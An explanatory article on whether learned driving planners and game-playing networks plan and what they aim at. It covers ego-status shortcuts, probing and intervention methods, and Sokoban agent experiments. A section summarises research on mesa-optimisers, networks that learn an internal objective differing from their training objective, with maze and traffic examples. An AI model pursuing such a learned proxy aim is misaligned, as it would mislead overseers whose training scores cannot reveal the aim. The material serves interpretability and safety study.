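# Evidence of Planning Inside Game-Playing Networks and What It Offers for Reading Driving Planners

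## Learned driving planners and the question of what they aim at

A self-driving car's motion planner decides where the car will go over the next few seconds, and how fast. Engineers call the car it controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. The planner uses a description of the surroundings that the perception system produces from camera, lidar and radar signals. The controls then turn the planned path into steering, throttle and braking. In many recent systems, a single neural network does both perception and planning.

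Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published a fairly complete description of one such network in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The network receives five seconds of history: the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights, and the road as a set of line segments. For planning, it also receives a rough route to the destination. It builds a path by choosing one short displacement at a time from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. In simulation, the car follows only the first tenth of a second of the path before the network plans again.

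### Costs that a person can read, and costs that nobody wrote

The traditional way to choose a path is to generate many candidates and score each with a written cost function. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, wrote a small one for stopping behind a stationary obstacle. They compute a safe stopping distance

$$d_{\text{safe}} = d - \ell - L - b,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle's centre, $\ell$ is half the obstacle's length, $L$ allows for the ego vehicle's own front end and $b$ is a safety buffer. The main term of the cost grows roughly with the square of the distance by which a planned path overshoots that point. Smaller terms penalise excess speed, rolling backwards and sudden changes of acceleration. Anyone who wants to know what this cost favours can read it off: stop short of the obstacle, and do it smoothly.

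A learned planner computes its path using millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer wrote down what makes it choose one path over another. Its implicit aim is whatever the network's processing favours when it settles on one future over another. That aim may be something a person would recognise, such as reaching the exit without hitting anyone, or it may be a patchwork of habits that happen to produce decent driving.

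Real systems often mix the two kinds. Waymo's research planner draws 128 sample paths from the network and then applies a written rule, which picks the path $y_i$ with the lowest value of

$$\text{average distance from } y_i \text{ to the samples} \;-\; \alpha\,(\text{progress of } y_i - \text{average progress}).$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how assertive the driving is, and Baniodeh and colleagues set it by hand for each model so that all the models had roughly the same driving style. But the rule only chooses among the 128 paths the network supplies, so no value of $\alpha$ will help if they all pass too close to a cyclist.

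*VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies its hand-written penalty during training instead. The planner scores 4,096 candidate paths drawn from human driving. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the human did, and the penalty lowers the probability of any candidate that conflicts with a road boundary or with another vehicle's actual future movement. A person can read the penalty, but that doesn't show how it shaped the weights that drive the car.

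### Copying and reward

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy recorded actions. Baniodeh and colleagues used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, and trained their networks to give high probability to the recorded movements of both the ego vehicle and other road users. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a network to improve. In behaviour cloning, it is how closely the network's predictions match the recordings.

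Suppose the recordings show a driver slowing down behind a bus at a red light. One network might respond to the light, another might keep a gap to the bus, and a third might continue whatever deceleration had already begun. If these rules produce the same driving in every recorded situation, all three networks get the same training score, so the objective cannot determine which one training produces.

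Reinforcement learning lets the network act, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. The reward might add points for progress and subtract points for collisions. The network doesn't need to copy anyone, and it is exposed to its own mistakes, but what it aims at remains ambiguous. Where traffic nearly always flows towards the destination, following the traffic gets almost as much reward as heading for the destination. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example: the rule "find the vehicle in front and follow it at a safe distance" works in most scenes but fails badly in the rare scenes where it is unsafe. The trained network can also run without computing the reward.

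Developers now combine the two methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, with feedback from a learned model called the "Critic". Part of Waymo's training objective is therefore inside a learned model, where nobody can simply read it. The post also describes a separate onboard layer that checks the driving model's paths before the car follows them.

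### Who builds them, and how large they are

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 research models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). They found that, for the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model.

None of these documents discloses the size of the network that drives Waymo's passengers. The 2025 post says that Waymo trains large "teacher" models, too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. One component of the underlying model draws on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which suggests that the teachers are much larger than the 2025 research models, but that is a guess. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the onboard computer, including custom chips that perform over 1,000 trillion operations per second, but does not give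 the model's size.

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes more detail. Its Alpamayo vision-language-action models take in camera video, write a short piece of reasoning in words, and then generate a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compares versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in the main network, and the largest had an 11% lower path error than the smallest. The version released in March 2026 has 8.2 billion parameters in the main network and 2.3 billion in the part that generates the path, according to its model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The August 2026 version has 32 billion and 2.3 billion, according to *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which makes it nearly 40,000 times the size of the smallest model in Waymo's study. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on this version after its initial training, according to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop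 Training*.

### Why a good score does not reveal an aim

There are two standard ways to score a planner. An open-loop test replays a recording of a human driving and measures how far the planner's path lies from the one the human drove. The planner's choices don't change its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation, so a small error puts the car slightly out of position a second later, and the planner has to continue from there.

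*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a weakness in open-loop scores by testing planners on nuScenes, a widely used public collection of driving recordings. One planner, Ego-MLP, was a very simple network with no cameras or map. It received only the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. The study compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, each tested with and without the same information about the ego vehicle's motion (its "ego status").

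| Planner | Average path error (m) | Collisions with road users and obstacles (%) | Paths crossing a road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

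Ego-MLP, which uses no camera input, beats UniAD on path error and roughly ties with VAD. Without ego status, both camera-based planners do worse than driving straight ahead. This is in large part because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight, where carrying on as before is usually the right answer. The last column shows a measure that Li and colleagues introduced. On this measure, UniAD leaves the road less often than Ego-MLP even without ego status, so its cameras do contribute something that the usual scores don't capture.

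Li and colleagues then blanked out every camera image fed to VAD. Its perception collapsed, but its planned paths barely changed. When they set the car's speed in the input to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. This reliance on the car's own motion is called the ego-status shortcut. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites it as a reason to treat low open-loop error as weak evidence that a planner reasons about the scene at all.

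Closed-loop testing helps only up to a point. Baniodeh and colleagues found that closed-loop failures fell along with open-loop error as they scaled up a single design, a better match than earlier studies had found when comparing different designs. Their test counts a run as a failure if the car collides, or progresses much more or much less than the human driver did. A planner could pass that test for good or bad reasons if none of the scenarios reveal the difference.

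Newer planners still use this shortcut. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, a 2026 conference paper, Tang, Feng and colleagues describe planners that "drive by inertia". They attribute this mainly to network design, because many systems mix the car's speed into the scene description early, which lets the planning part rely on speed and bypass the scene. Their remedy is a network with two branches, one of which describes the scene without using the ego status.

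The most detailed 2026 evidence comes from Cercola and colleagues, who tested Alpamayo 1.5. In 273 moments from real recordings, the distance that the model planned to travel correlated with the car's own speed at 0.645 and with the distance to a stationary object ahead at 0.009. That comparison is less damning than it looks, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and no braking was necessary. The simulated tests are harder to explain away. With a stationary obstacle placed in the car's lane, 58.1% of the model's sampled paths ran into it. In a separate test on recorded clips, removing the record of past motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. (Vision mattered considerably more for steering.)

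The failure also occurred in closed-loop testing. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in a reconstructed scene, the rate of frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, even though gentle braking would have been enough to avoid a collision. The obstacles were all synthetic, so these figures can't be used to estimate crash rates on real roads.

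Withholding the speed may not be enough. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a planner that works from video and gets no separate speed input, and it collided in the same closed-loop scenes at the same rate as Alpamayo. Video still shows how fast the car is going. When they fed VaVAM a single repeated frame, its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle. The two models differ in too many other ways for these results to establish the cause.

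Alpamayo could have held its speed and collided with the obstacle either because it never registered the obstacle or because it registered it but failed to pass the information to the part that sets the speed. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the planner. The collision alone does not establish that Alpamayo "aims" to hold its speed.

### Activations, probes and interventions

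A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and combines them using its weights to produce a new list. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. These change with what is in front of the car, while the weights stay the same from scene to scene.

Suppose a van has stopped 20 metres ahead. To test whether the network has detected it, an investigator collects activations from thousands of scenes, some with a van in the lane and some without, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe also works on scenes it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the van. The planner may not use that information, however, because a network can carry information that never affects its output.

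An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. The investigator runs the network on an empty road and, partway through the layers, changes the activations to values that the probe would classify as "van ahead". If the planned speed drops, the later layers respond to those values. If the speed stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may not use that information, or the probe may rely on a different pattern from the one the network uses.

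The results from Alpamayo show why the probe alone is not enough. Cercola and colleagues trained a probe to detect an obstacle from the model's visual activations, and it scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model produced paths that ran into it. At 8 metres, most paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The researchers used their handwritten stopping cost to steer the path during generation, supplying the obstacle's exact position, and the share of paths hitting the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. So the model's activations contained information about the obstacle, and the model could produce a stop. Jeon and colleagues have used both probes and interventions on much smaller driving policies.

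### Two games where a plan is easier to check

A driving plan is hard to look for inside a network because space is continuous, many paths are equally acceptable, and other drivers keep changing the situation. Board games remove most of these difficulties, because moves are discrete and an investigator can compare what a probe finds with the moves the network later makes.

Sokoban is a puzzle about a warehouse keeper. The player moves around a walled grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. The puzzle is solved when every box is on a marked target square. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so if that corner isn't a target, the puzzle is lost. The game appeals to people who study planning because a careless early push can ruin a solution dozens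 of moves later.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries activations from one step to the next, and it learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the game's rules, but it runs through its layers several times before each move.

Leela is the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine that learned by playing against itself. In normal play, the engine combines this network with a separate search that tries out lines of play. Researchers turn that search off when they study whether the network looks ahead by itself.

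## Deciding what would count as planning and as an aim

Before looking for a plan inside the DRC agent or Leela, an investigator has to decide what would count as one. Researchers use several definitions, and the same evidence can meet one definition but not another.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC agent and needed a definition that they could check against its activations. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On their account, an agent is planning if it meets three conditions:

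1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

To test the first condition, they look for activations that correspond to future moves or to the effects of those moves on the board. To test the third, they change those activations and check whether the agent's play changes. A network's forecast of its next ten moves would fail the third condition if no later layer used it.

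The second condition is the hardest to check. Bush and colleagues treat it as met when there are signs that the agent avoids bad plans or improves them. But a network that drops a blocked route may have predicted that the route would fail, or a later layer may simply have replaced a rough guess with a better one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, turn the first and third conditions into a formula. Let $z_t$ be the network's activations now, $s_k$ a possible later state of the puzzle, and $a_k$ the action the agent will take there. The network "causally represents" a plan if some simple classifier $m$ satisfies

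$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{on average, for } k > t,$$

and if the match still holds after someone modifies $z_t$. In other words, the classifier reads the future moves from the present activations, and when an investigator edits the activations, the agent makes the moves that the classifier now reads. The formula leaves out evaluation entirely, so a network could pass it without ever weighing up a consequence.

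Many reinforcement learning researchers set a stricter standard than either team, reserving the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts what the environment will do next. MuZero, a standard example, is a game-playing program that learns such a model and then runs a tree search on it. The DRC agent has no such component by design, so Bush and colleagues require only that an agent predict consequences somehow. Someone who insists on a world model could accept all their experiments and still not call what the agent does planning.

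In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who designed the DRC agent, took the opposite approach and proposed judging planning by behaviour alone. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. There is little reason to exclude it if all that matters is how well the agent plays. The internal workings matter much more to someone who wants to know what the agent aims at, because such a network may contain no representation of a goal to find or change.

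### Heuristic, look-ahead and search

Suppose that in a chess game White can capture an undefended bishop with a rook. That rook is the only piece guarding White's back rank, where the king is trapped behind its own pawns, so after the capture Black can checkmate with a rook.

A heuristic maps features of the present position to a move without representing what happens next. The heuristic "take undefended pieces" loses the game here, but a network could avoid the mate by using another heuristic, "keep a rook at home while the king has no escape square." A network that looks ahead represents the capture and Black's reply, and avoids the capture because of that representation. A network that searches compares several futures, such as capturing with the rook, capturing with a knight, and first moving a pawn to let the king out, and picks the one with the best outcome.

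A car behind a stopped bus illustrates the same differences. A planner with the heuristic "don't cross the centre line when an oncoming car is within 80 metres" will wait. A planner with look-ahead will also wait, because it represents that pulling out would put it alongside the bus in four seconds, in the same place as the oncoming car. A planner that searches compares pulling out now, pulling out after the oncoming car has passed, and staying behind the bus. All three can drive identically on this street, but they may behave differently when the oncoming vehicle is a motorcycle travelling at twice the usual speed.

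Taufeeque and colleagues define search similarly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network that keeps revising one plan is not searching by that definition, but it could still meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions if predicted consequences drive the revisions.

What an investigator should look for depends on whether a driving planner searches. A planner that ranks several futures must use some criterion to rank them, and that criterion is a good candidate for its implicit aim. A planner made of heuristics may have no single part where an investigator could find its aim.

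### Three things people call an aim

When engineers say that a network "aims" at something, they can mean its training objective, a destination it receives as input, or its implicit aim.

In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the training objective is total reward. The agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gets 10 for finishing the puzzle and loses 0.1 for every step. The destinations are the target squares, which appear in the network's input image. The implicit aim could be finishing the puzzle or getting each box onto the nearest target as soon as possible. The second aim works on easy levels but fails on some hard ones.

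A supplied destination is different from an implicit aim, though the two are easy to confuse. Waymo's research planner receives a rough route as input. If changing the route makes the car turn left instead of right, that shows the network responds to the input, but not what the planner would give up to follow the route. It might follow the route only where other traffic is going the same way, or it might accept a tight gap to avoid missing a turn.

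### What a mesa-optimiser is

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that has an aim in a strong sense. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The resulting network is a mesa-optimiser if it also searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal objective the mesa-objective, and define the behavioural objective as the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions alone.

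Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimiser. It reliably keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself runs no search. They conclude that being an optimiser depends on internal structure, so watching a system's behaviour can't settle whether it is one.

The objective a network learns can differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, and nobody could have predicted which from its training score.

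They also offer a simple model of when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. Let $P$ be the total optimisation effort that training spends, $N$ the number of situations that each need their own way of acting, $x$ the amount of optimisation the network does on the spot, and $f(x)$ the effort training must spend to produce a network that can do that much. The best choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right).$$

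Training has to divide its remaining effort among all $N$ situations, while the network can apply all of $x$ to the one it currently faces. As $N$ grows, it becomes better to have the network do more of the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Among the other influences they list, memory that lasts from one step to the next makes a mesa-optimiser more likely, and pressure to compute quickly makes one less likely. They also suggest that a network trained to predict people, who often act as optimisers, might learn machinery that it can reuse for optimising.

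The enormous variety of streets and the use of behaviour cloning, which trains a planner to predict people, both favour mesa-optimisation in driving planners, but the need to answer within a fraction of a second works against it. These pressures don't establish whether a particular planner is a mesa-optimiser.

The definition is also stricter than an audit of a driving planner needs. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make a system's objective coherent, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A planner that never compares two plans could still tend to keep its speed in every scene, with bad results.

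### Guez and colleagues' behavioural tests

Behavioural tests need few resources and no access to the weights, so it makes sense to run them first. Guez and colleagues built the DRC agent from a standard component, the ConvLSTM, whose memory is a grid in which each position corresponds to a position on the board. The design has two settings, the number of stacked layers and the number of times the network runs through the stack before each move. Most later work sets both to three, written DRC(3,3), which gives nine layer computations per move.

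They reasoned that an agent that plans should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. On 10 × 10 Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, they compared it with ordinary networks and with networks whose designers had built in some planning structure. These are the shares of unseen test levels that each solved:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps of play (%) | After 1 billion steps (%) |
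|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80 | 99 |
| Large residual network | none | 14 | 96 |
| Convolutional network | none | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | simulates possible futures | 21 | 84 |
| ATreeC | builds a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | imitates dynamic programming | 12 | 56 |

The agent also handled levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) solved 3.5% fewer levels, while the smaller version, DRC(1,1), solved 18.5% fewer. To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained both versions on only 10,000 different levels instead of 900,000. The gap between performance on the training levels and on new ones was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). The larger network memorised less, whereas one might expect it to memorise more if it were storing answers.

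These results are weak evidence of planning. The large residual network has no memory and runs through its layers only once per move, yet it still reached 96% on these puzzles.

The third test is more specific. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle while the network kept running on the same picture. Researchers now call these thinking steps. With them, the DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory showed no such improvement. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only puzzles that a small DRC agent failed in ten attempts when they wiped its memory before every move, so the set favours puzzles where a single quick pass isn't enough.

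Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The puzzles that needed thinking time tended to have longer solutions. On levels the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one such puzzle, without thinking time, it moved a box out of order and blocked the only way to get another box to its target. With thinking time, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

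Bush and colleagues designed a harder version of this test. They placed a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The obvious first push scores a point immediately but seals the corridor, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. Their DRC agent solved none of the 200 such levels when it had to move at once, but solved the vast majority when it had enough thinking steps.

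### Pacing before the first push

If extra computation helps so much, training should reward an agent for finding a way to get it. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step lowered its score by 0.1 points and changed nothing on the board. They call this pacing and found 13,702 such cycles on the medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

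FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the study, tested in several ways whether the cycles served as thinking time. When the agent was given six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The researchers also held the agent still just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as when it had cycled for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution on the training levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an earlier summary from FAR.AI, reports that 82.39% of cycles vanished when the agent had an equal number of thinking steps first.

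For another check, they retrained the agent with an extra action, standing still, and made it cheaper than moving. Across these agents, the cheaper standing still was, the more often they used it, while the total time spent on cycles and standing still stayed about the same. That is what one would expect if the agent had been walking in circles mainly because it had no other way to wait. (The share of puzzles solved did range from 70% down to 60% across these agents, a larger change than the description "similar" in the study suggests.)

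Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate. Their evidence supports a weaker reading, that training favoured pacing because the extra computation helps. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle scored an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, and they infer that the network probably doesn't represent that it is pacing. They also excluded cycles after the last box the agent managed to place, because the agent circles until time runs out when a puzzle has become unsolvable, and that time can't be spent on a solution.

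### How a heuristic agent could pass

An agent with no plan could benefit from thinking time. Its network might mark squares from which a box can never reach a target, starting with the corners and spreading the marks outwards by one square per pass through its layers. A second set of marks might spread along corridors to label squares that must stay clear. Early on, the marks are incomplete, and an agent following the simple rule "push a box towards a target unless the square is marked" makes mistakes. After a few more passes, the marks have settled and the agent makes fewer mistakes with the same rule.

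This imaginary agent would solve more puzzles when given thinking steps, and reward would reinforce pacing. It would handle new layouts and extra boxes, since its local rules apply anywhere on the board. It could even leave Bush and colleagues' corridor open. Yet it would never represent a sequence of future moves. Bush and colleagues themselves note that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour in these environments.

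Such an agent is less likely the more varied the puzzles are, because each new kind of trap needs another rule, and at some point planning is simpler than adding rules. Behaviour alone can make the heuristic explanation less plausible but can't rule it out. Later probing showed that the plans read from the agent's activations improve during the thinking steps, which is evidence against the explanation that the agent only marks squares.

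An agent that has a real plan may or may not have found it by search. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed for a puzzle with the number of positions that A\*, a textbook search algorithm, examines to solve it, and found no clear relationship. They also looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the best, but say it might search in a way their tests missed.

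The Alignment Forum version of FAR.AI's earlier *Pacing Outside the Box* described the DRC agent as a mesa-optimiser, largely because it does better with more time. That label was premature under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires internal search and an explicit objective. Doing better with more time demonstrates neither. The agent's weights are better evidence, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, have since partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network of this kind. They found that certain channels of its memory store future moves, and that the weights connecting those channels encode changes in position.

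### Planners with a fixed amount of computation

A thinking-time test needs a network that can do more computation on the same problem. A feed-forward network can't, because it runs through its layers once and keeps no state between runs, so it computes the same answer each time it is given the same board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feed-forward residual network on Sokoban and could not give it thinking steps.

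Such a network could still plan. Guez and colleagues point out that a deep feed-forward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single pass, with each layer performing one iteration. An investigator can look for this by comparing early layers with later ones. Taufeeque and colleagues did so with probes on their residual network and found that the predicted box movements became more accurate through the early and middle layers. Without examining activations, the nearest equivalent is to train a deeper network and see whether it plays better, but any improvement could come from better heuristics.

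Some driving planners have adjustable computation, but adjusting it isn't always a good test of whether the network itself plans. Waymo's research planner can sample more paths, and a written rule then chooses among them. A better result would be evidence about the whole system and little evidence about the network, as it would be if Leela ran with its external search switched on. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so a tester could let them write more. The extra words would give the model more computation but also new text to respond to, and the tester would have to separate the two effects.

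A video planner with memory seems the closest match to the DRC agent, since one could freeze the scene and let the network run. This is harmless in Sokoban, where the board stays still while the agent waits. On a road, a repeated frame makes the car appear to have stopped. VaVAM's planned paths shortened when it was given a repeated frame, and an investigator running a thinking-time test could easily have mistaken that for careful braking. A fair test would have to add computation without changing what the input implies about speed, for instance by running the recurrent layers several more times on each frame of a moving video. Even then, a network trained with a fixed number of passes may behave erratically when given more, so a failure to improve would not show that it doesn't plan.

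## Reading and changing a plan in a Sokoban agent

The behavioural tests show that the DRC agent plays better with more time to compute, but they don't show what it computes in that time. To find out, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's future moves from its activations, and watched how those predictions developed while the network ran. They then changed the activations to see whether the agent would play differently.

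### The agent's memory

The agent is a DRC(3,3) that trained for 250 million steps of play and solves 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it trained on. The board is 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. For each square, the agent receives seven numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, which encode what the square contains, such as a wall, empty floor or a box on a target.

Each of the three layers has a memory, called its cell state, that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel contains one number for each square, so each layer has 32 channels, or 2,048 numbers in all.

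The agent runs through its layers three times per move, and researchers call each run a tick. Each square's update depends mostly on that square and its eight neighbours, so information tends to spread gradually across the board, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole board.

Given this layout, any plan the agent has that involves a particular square is probably stored at that square's position in the cell state.

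### Turning a plan into labels

A probe needs something definite to predict. Bush and colleagues defined two "square-level concepts", each of which describes the future of a single square:

- Agent Approach Direction, written $C_A$, records whether the agent will step onto the square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. (An episode is one attempt at a puzzle.)
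- Box Push Direction, written $C_B$, records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, which way the next box will go.

Each concept has five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER.

Suppose that at step 20 the agent pushes a box to the right off a square, and that it pushes no other box off that square during the episode. The square's Box Push Direction is RIGHT at every step up to the push and NEVER from then on. Each label depends on what the agent does later, and NEVER depends on the whole rest of the episode, so the researchers let the agent finish each puzzle before labeling every square at every step.

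The labels therefore record what this agent does, including its mistakes, so a list of correct solutions could not replace them. But if the agent plans at step 5 to push a box left and changes its plan at step 12, a probe that correctly detected the earlier plan is marked wrong.

One concept is the direction in which the agent arrives at a square, and the other is the direction in which a box leaves it. The two are linked because in Sokoban the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Bush and colleagues also tested the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives, but their smallest probes predicted both of these less well.

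### What the probes found

The smallest probe, which they call a 1 × 1 probe, looks at one square's position in one layer's cell state. It has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each class $k$. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in $g$ and adds up the results to get a score for the class:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Five classes with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, and the same 160 are used for all 64 squares. A 3 × 3 probe also takes the eight surrounding positions as input, so it has nine times as many parameters, 1,440.

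The probes are small so that they can't learn to solve Sokoban puzzles by themselves. Each one computes only a weighted sum of 32 numbers. A large classifier with access to the whole board might learn to solve the puzzles, and its success would then reveal little about the agent.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more, played on different levels. They didn't score them by accuracy, because most squares are NEVER and a probe that always gave that answer would look excellent. They used macro F1 instead. For each class, the F1 score combines precision (how many of the probe's answers of RIGHT are correct) with recall (how many of the true RIGHT squares it finds):

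$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so the four rare directions make up four-fifths of the score.

They also needed a baseline, because some future moves are easy to guess without looking inside the network. The agent will never step onto a wall, for example. They trained the same kinds of probe on the raw input, the seven numbers per square that the agent receives. Averaging their scores for the five classes gives these macro F1s:

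| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1 × 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the raw-board probe for box pushes, which scores 0.96 on NEVER and exactly zero on UP, DOWN and LEFT.

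The gap between 0.93 and 0.25 is partly due to a weak baseline. The 1 × 1 baseline sees only one square, while the network's activations at that position already include information from the rest of the board. With 3 × 3 probes, the baseline's scores roughly double and the network's rise only a little. An untrained DRC network would be a stronger baseline, since its activations also combine information from surrounding squares. Even so, a weighted sum of the trained network's activations at a single position can identify the agent's future moves, and the raw board contains no comparable encoding of them.

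The agent could also have stored its plan as a timetable, such as "left next, then left, then up". Bush and colleagues tested this with probes that looked at a layer's whole cell state, 10,240 parameters each, and tried to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on up to ten. These did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be more like a map with arrows drawn on it, which shows where the boxes will go but often leaves open which one goes first. (The test only rules out a timetable that a linear probe can find.)

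### How a decoded plan develops

Bush and colleagues pictured the plan at each tick by applying a 1 × 1 probe to all 64 positions and drawing an arrow wherever the probe's output was a direction. The arrows usually form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. These box routes contain far fewer errors than the agent's walking routes, and most of the walking errors are in stretches where the agent isn't pushing anything. That suggests the network computes the box routes first and fills in the walking afterwards.

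In one level, a chain of arrows grows forward from the bottom-right box while another grows backward from the top-right target, until the two meet. This is called bidirectional search, and it can be much more efficient than searching from one end only. The network also extends routes for several boxes in a single tick, because each update covers the whole board.

Other pictures show plans changing. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they show a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another level, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target, though one of them can't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the arrows for the other box lead somewhere else.

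Bush and colleagues treat these changes as evidence for their second condition, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. This is the weakest part of their case. The evidence, which they describe as qualitative, is a set of pictures from levels they designed by hand, with five examples of each pattern. The pictures show a better route replacing a bad one, but they don't show that the network dropped the first route because it predicted the failure, or that it gave two complete routes a value each and chose the higher.

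The examples in which the researchers changed the level partway through are slightly stronger evidence, because the cause of the revision is known. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five levels shown. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in only three of five levels, so the network does not always plan the best available route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

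They also ran levels with no agent on the board, so no plan could be carried out. The arrows still connected boxes to targets, but in some of these levels they later faded, and nobody has explained why.

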